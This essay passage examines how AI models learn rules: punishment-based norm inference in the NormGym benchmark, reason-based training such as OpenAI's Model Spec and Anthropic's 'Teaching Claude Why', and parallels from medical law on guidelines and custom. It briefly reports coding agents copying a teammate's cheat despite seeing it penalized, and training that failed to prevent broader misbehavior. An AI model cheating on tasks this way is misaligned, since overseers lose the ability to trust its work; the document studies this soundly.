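People also learn rules by watching who gets punished. Punishment can show that an action is forbidden even when everyone does it, so it provides information that how often people do it does not. Li, Zhang and colleagues built NormGym to test whether language models can use that information.

In NormGym, a newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or post office along with other agents, each with its own errands. The community has one of 50 hidden rules, such as which door to leave by or how to form a queue. The rules are arbitrary so that a model can't rely on manners it learned in training. Agents can break the rule, but a red X immediately appears on any agent that does, and the newcomer also loses reward. After 200 steps, the newcomer must apply whatever rule it has inferred to new situations, without further learning.

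Claude Opus 5 completed its errands without breaking the rule in 55.3% of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. The errands themselves were easy, and Opus 5 completed 95.7% of them. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule rather than following it.

The models learned most from their own penalties, less from other agents' penalties and almost nothing from watching others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this imaginary rule without penalty, but revised the belief only after it was penalized itself. Similarly, in Vaid's experiments with teams of coding agents, most of the agents that saw a teammate penalized for cheating copied the cheat anyway.

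Training on related tasks helped only modestly. The researchers fine-tuned a small model to choose permitted actions and judge other agents' moves. Its success rate on unfamiliar rules of the same general type rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still barely updated its beliefs after watching others.

If a system learns mainly from its own penalties, it has to break rules to discover them. Such mistakes are tolerable when a care-home robot sits in someone's favorite chair, but not when a program prescribes drugs. Real sanctions are also unreliable, and people can't penalize harms they haven't noticed. If a community punishes only 5% of violations, there is about a 60% chance that ten in a row will go unpunished, so a newcomer who sees no punishment has learned very little about whether the behavior is allowed.

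### Giving models principles and reasons

The NormGym results suggest that telling a model the rule works better than having it infer the rule. But explicit rules don't cover unfamiliar situations, so AI developers have started to give models the reasons behind the rules as well.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes how the company reorganized its public rules for its models around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under these rules, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and under human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. It argues that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't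 cover, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter.

Some evidence supports this approach. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehavior to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, although advising someone on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

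That last result matters most here. Examples of good behavior taught the models what to do in similar situations, while material about reasons influenced their behavior in a wider range of situations. But such training does not always work. Jose and Stastny's invented documents about cheating changed what a model said about cheating but did not prevent the broader misbehavior that followed. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training generalize better than others, but poor generalization could still be the usual result.

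A principle also can't replace facts. In 1988, a model with a genuine goal of helping patients and a full understanding of why that mattered could still have recommended encainide.

### Wrong, incomplete and disputed rules

Every explicit rule creates a new way to be wrong, and the American Law Institute responds to this cautiously in its treatment of clinical guidelines. According to Healthcare Perspectives Blog, following an authoritative guideline can support a doctor's defense, but departing from one can't by itself prove negligence. Doctors can therefore depart from a guideline that doesn't suit the patient. A software filter that blocks every departure is much stricter than the law.

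Rules are incomplete even when people agree on their purpose. Epstein points out that a ban on killing is easy to evade unless it covers someone who sets a trap or leaves out poison. It also has to make exceptions for self-defense and insanity. Lawyers took centuries to work out these details by arguing over particular cases. A developer who writes a one-page policy should expect to revise it for a long time.

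Other disagreements reflect different experience. When Ziems and colleagues asked outside evaluators to check NormBank, a majority considered only about half of the entries fully correct. One annotator knew that Cambodians honor their ancestors at New Year, but another didn't and marked the custom as unexpected. More labels would show how many people hold each view, but the developer would still have to decide whose view counts.

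### Who decides

Hand answered that "courts must in the end say what is required". The Institute divides the job between doctors, who testify about what their profession regards as competent, and jurors, who decide which doctors to believe. This gives experts considerable influence without letting them excuse each other completely.

Experts often have interests of their own. Peters cites studies in which cardiologists who performed invasive procedures recommended them far more often than those who didn't, and doctors who owned a laboratory ordered more tests. The same concern applies to AI companies that write the rules for their own products. OpenAI sets the boundaries in its Model Spec and profits from the models that operate within them.

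Interested parties can fight over even the wording of a standard. An early draft of the Institute's restatement came close to presuming that customary care is good care. Patients' lawyers opposed the draft most fiercely because they thought it gave custom too much weight, though Peters had expected doctors' lawyers to attack it for abandoning custom. The drafters removed the presumption and kept a statement that prevailing practice is usually competent.

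Balagopalan and colleagues recommend including representative groups of people in such judgments, because answers are likely to vary between cultures and over time. That would make the process fairer, but a representative group can still be wrong about facts, and a majority may care little about a harm that affects only a few people. The people who know most about medical harm are not the ones who bear the risk, so neither group should decide alone.

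### Harms that nobody knows about yet

No authority can write a rule against a harm that nobody has discovered. The remedy is to run experiments on common practices as much as on new ones, because people rarely think to test the common ones.

Experiments can also miss harms that are small or slow to appear. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial with about 360 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in deaths as large as the one in CAST's preliminary report. If the two heart drugs had added only a tenth as many deaths, the same chance of detecting the difference would have required about 22,000 patients in each group. To detect kidney damage that a treatment causes after ten years, a trial has to last at least that long.

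Standards based on custom also make experiments harder. According to Peters, courts found ways to protect doctors who ran well-supervised clinical trials, but doctors who tried something new in ordinary practice still risked being sued for departing from custom. An OOD defense similarly limits an AI system by blocking the unfamiliar treatment that a trial would need to compare with the familiar one. A hospital that wants to learn which of its habits are harmful therefore has to make an explicit exception for trials that have patients' consent and a monitoring board that can stop them early.
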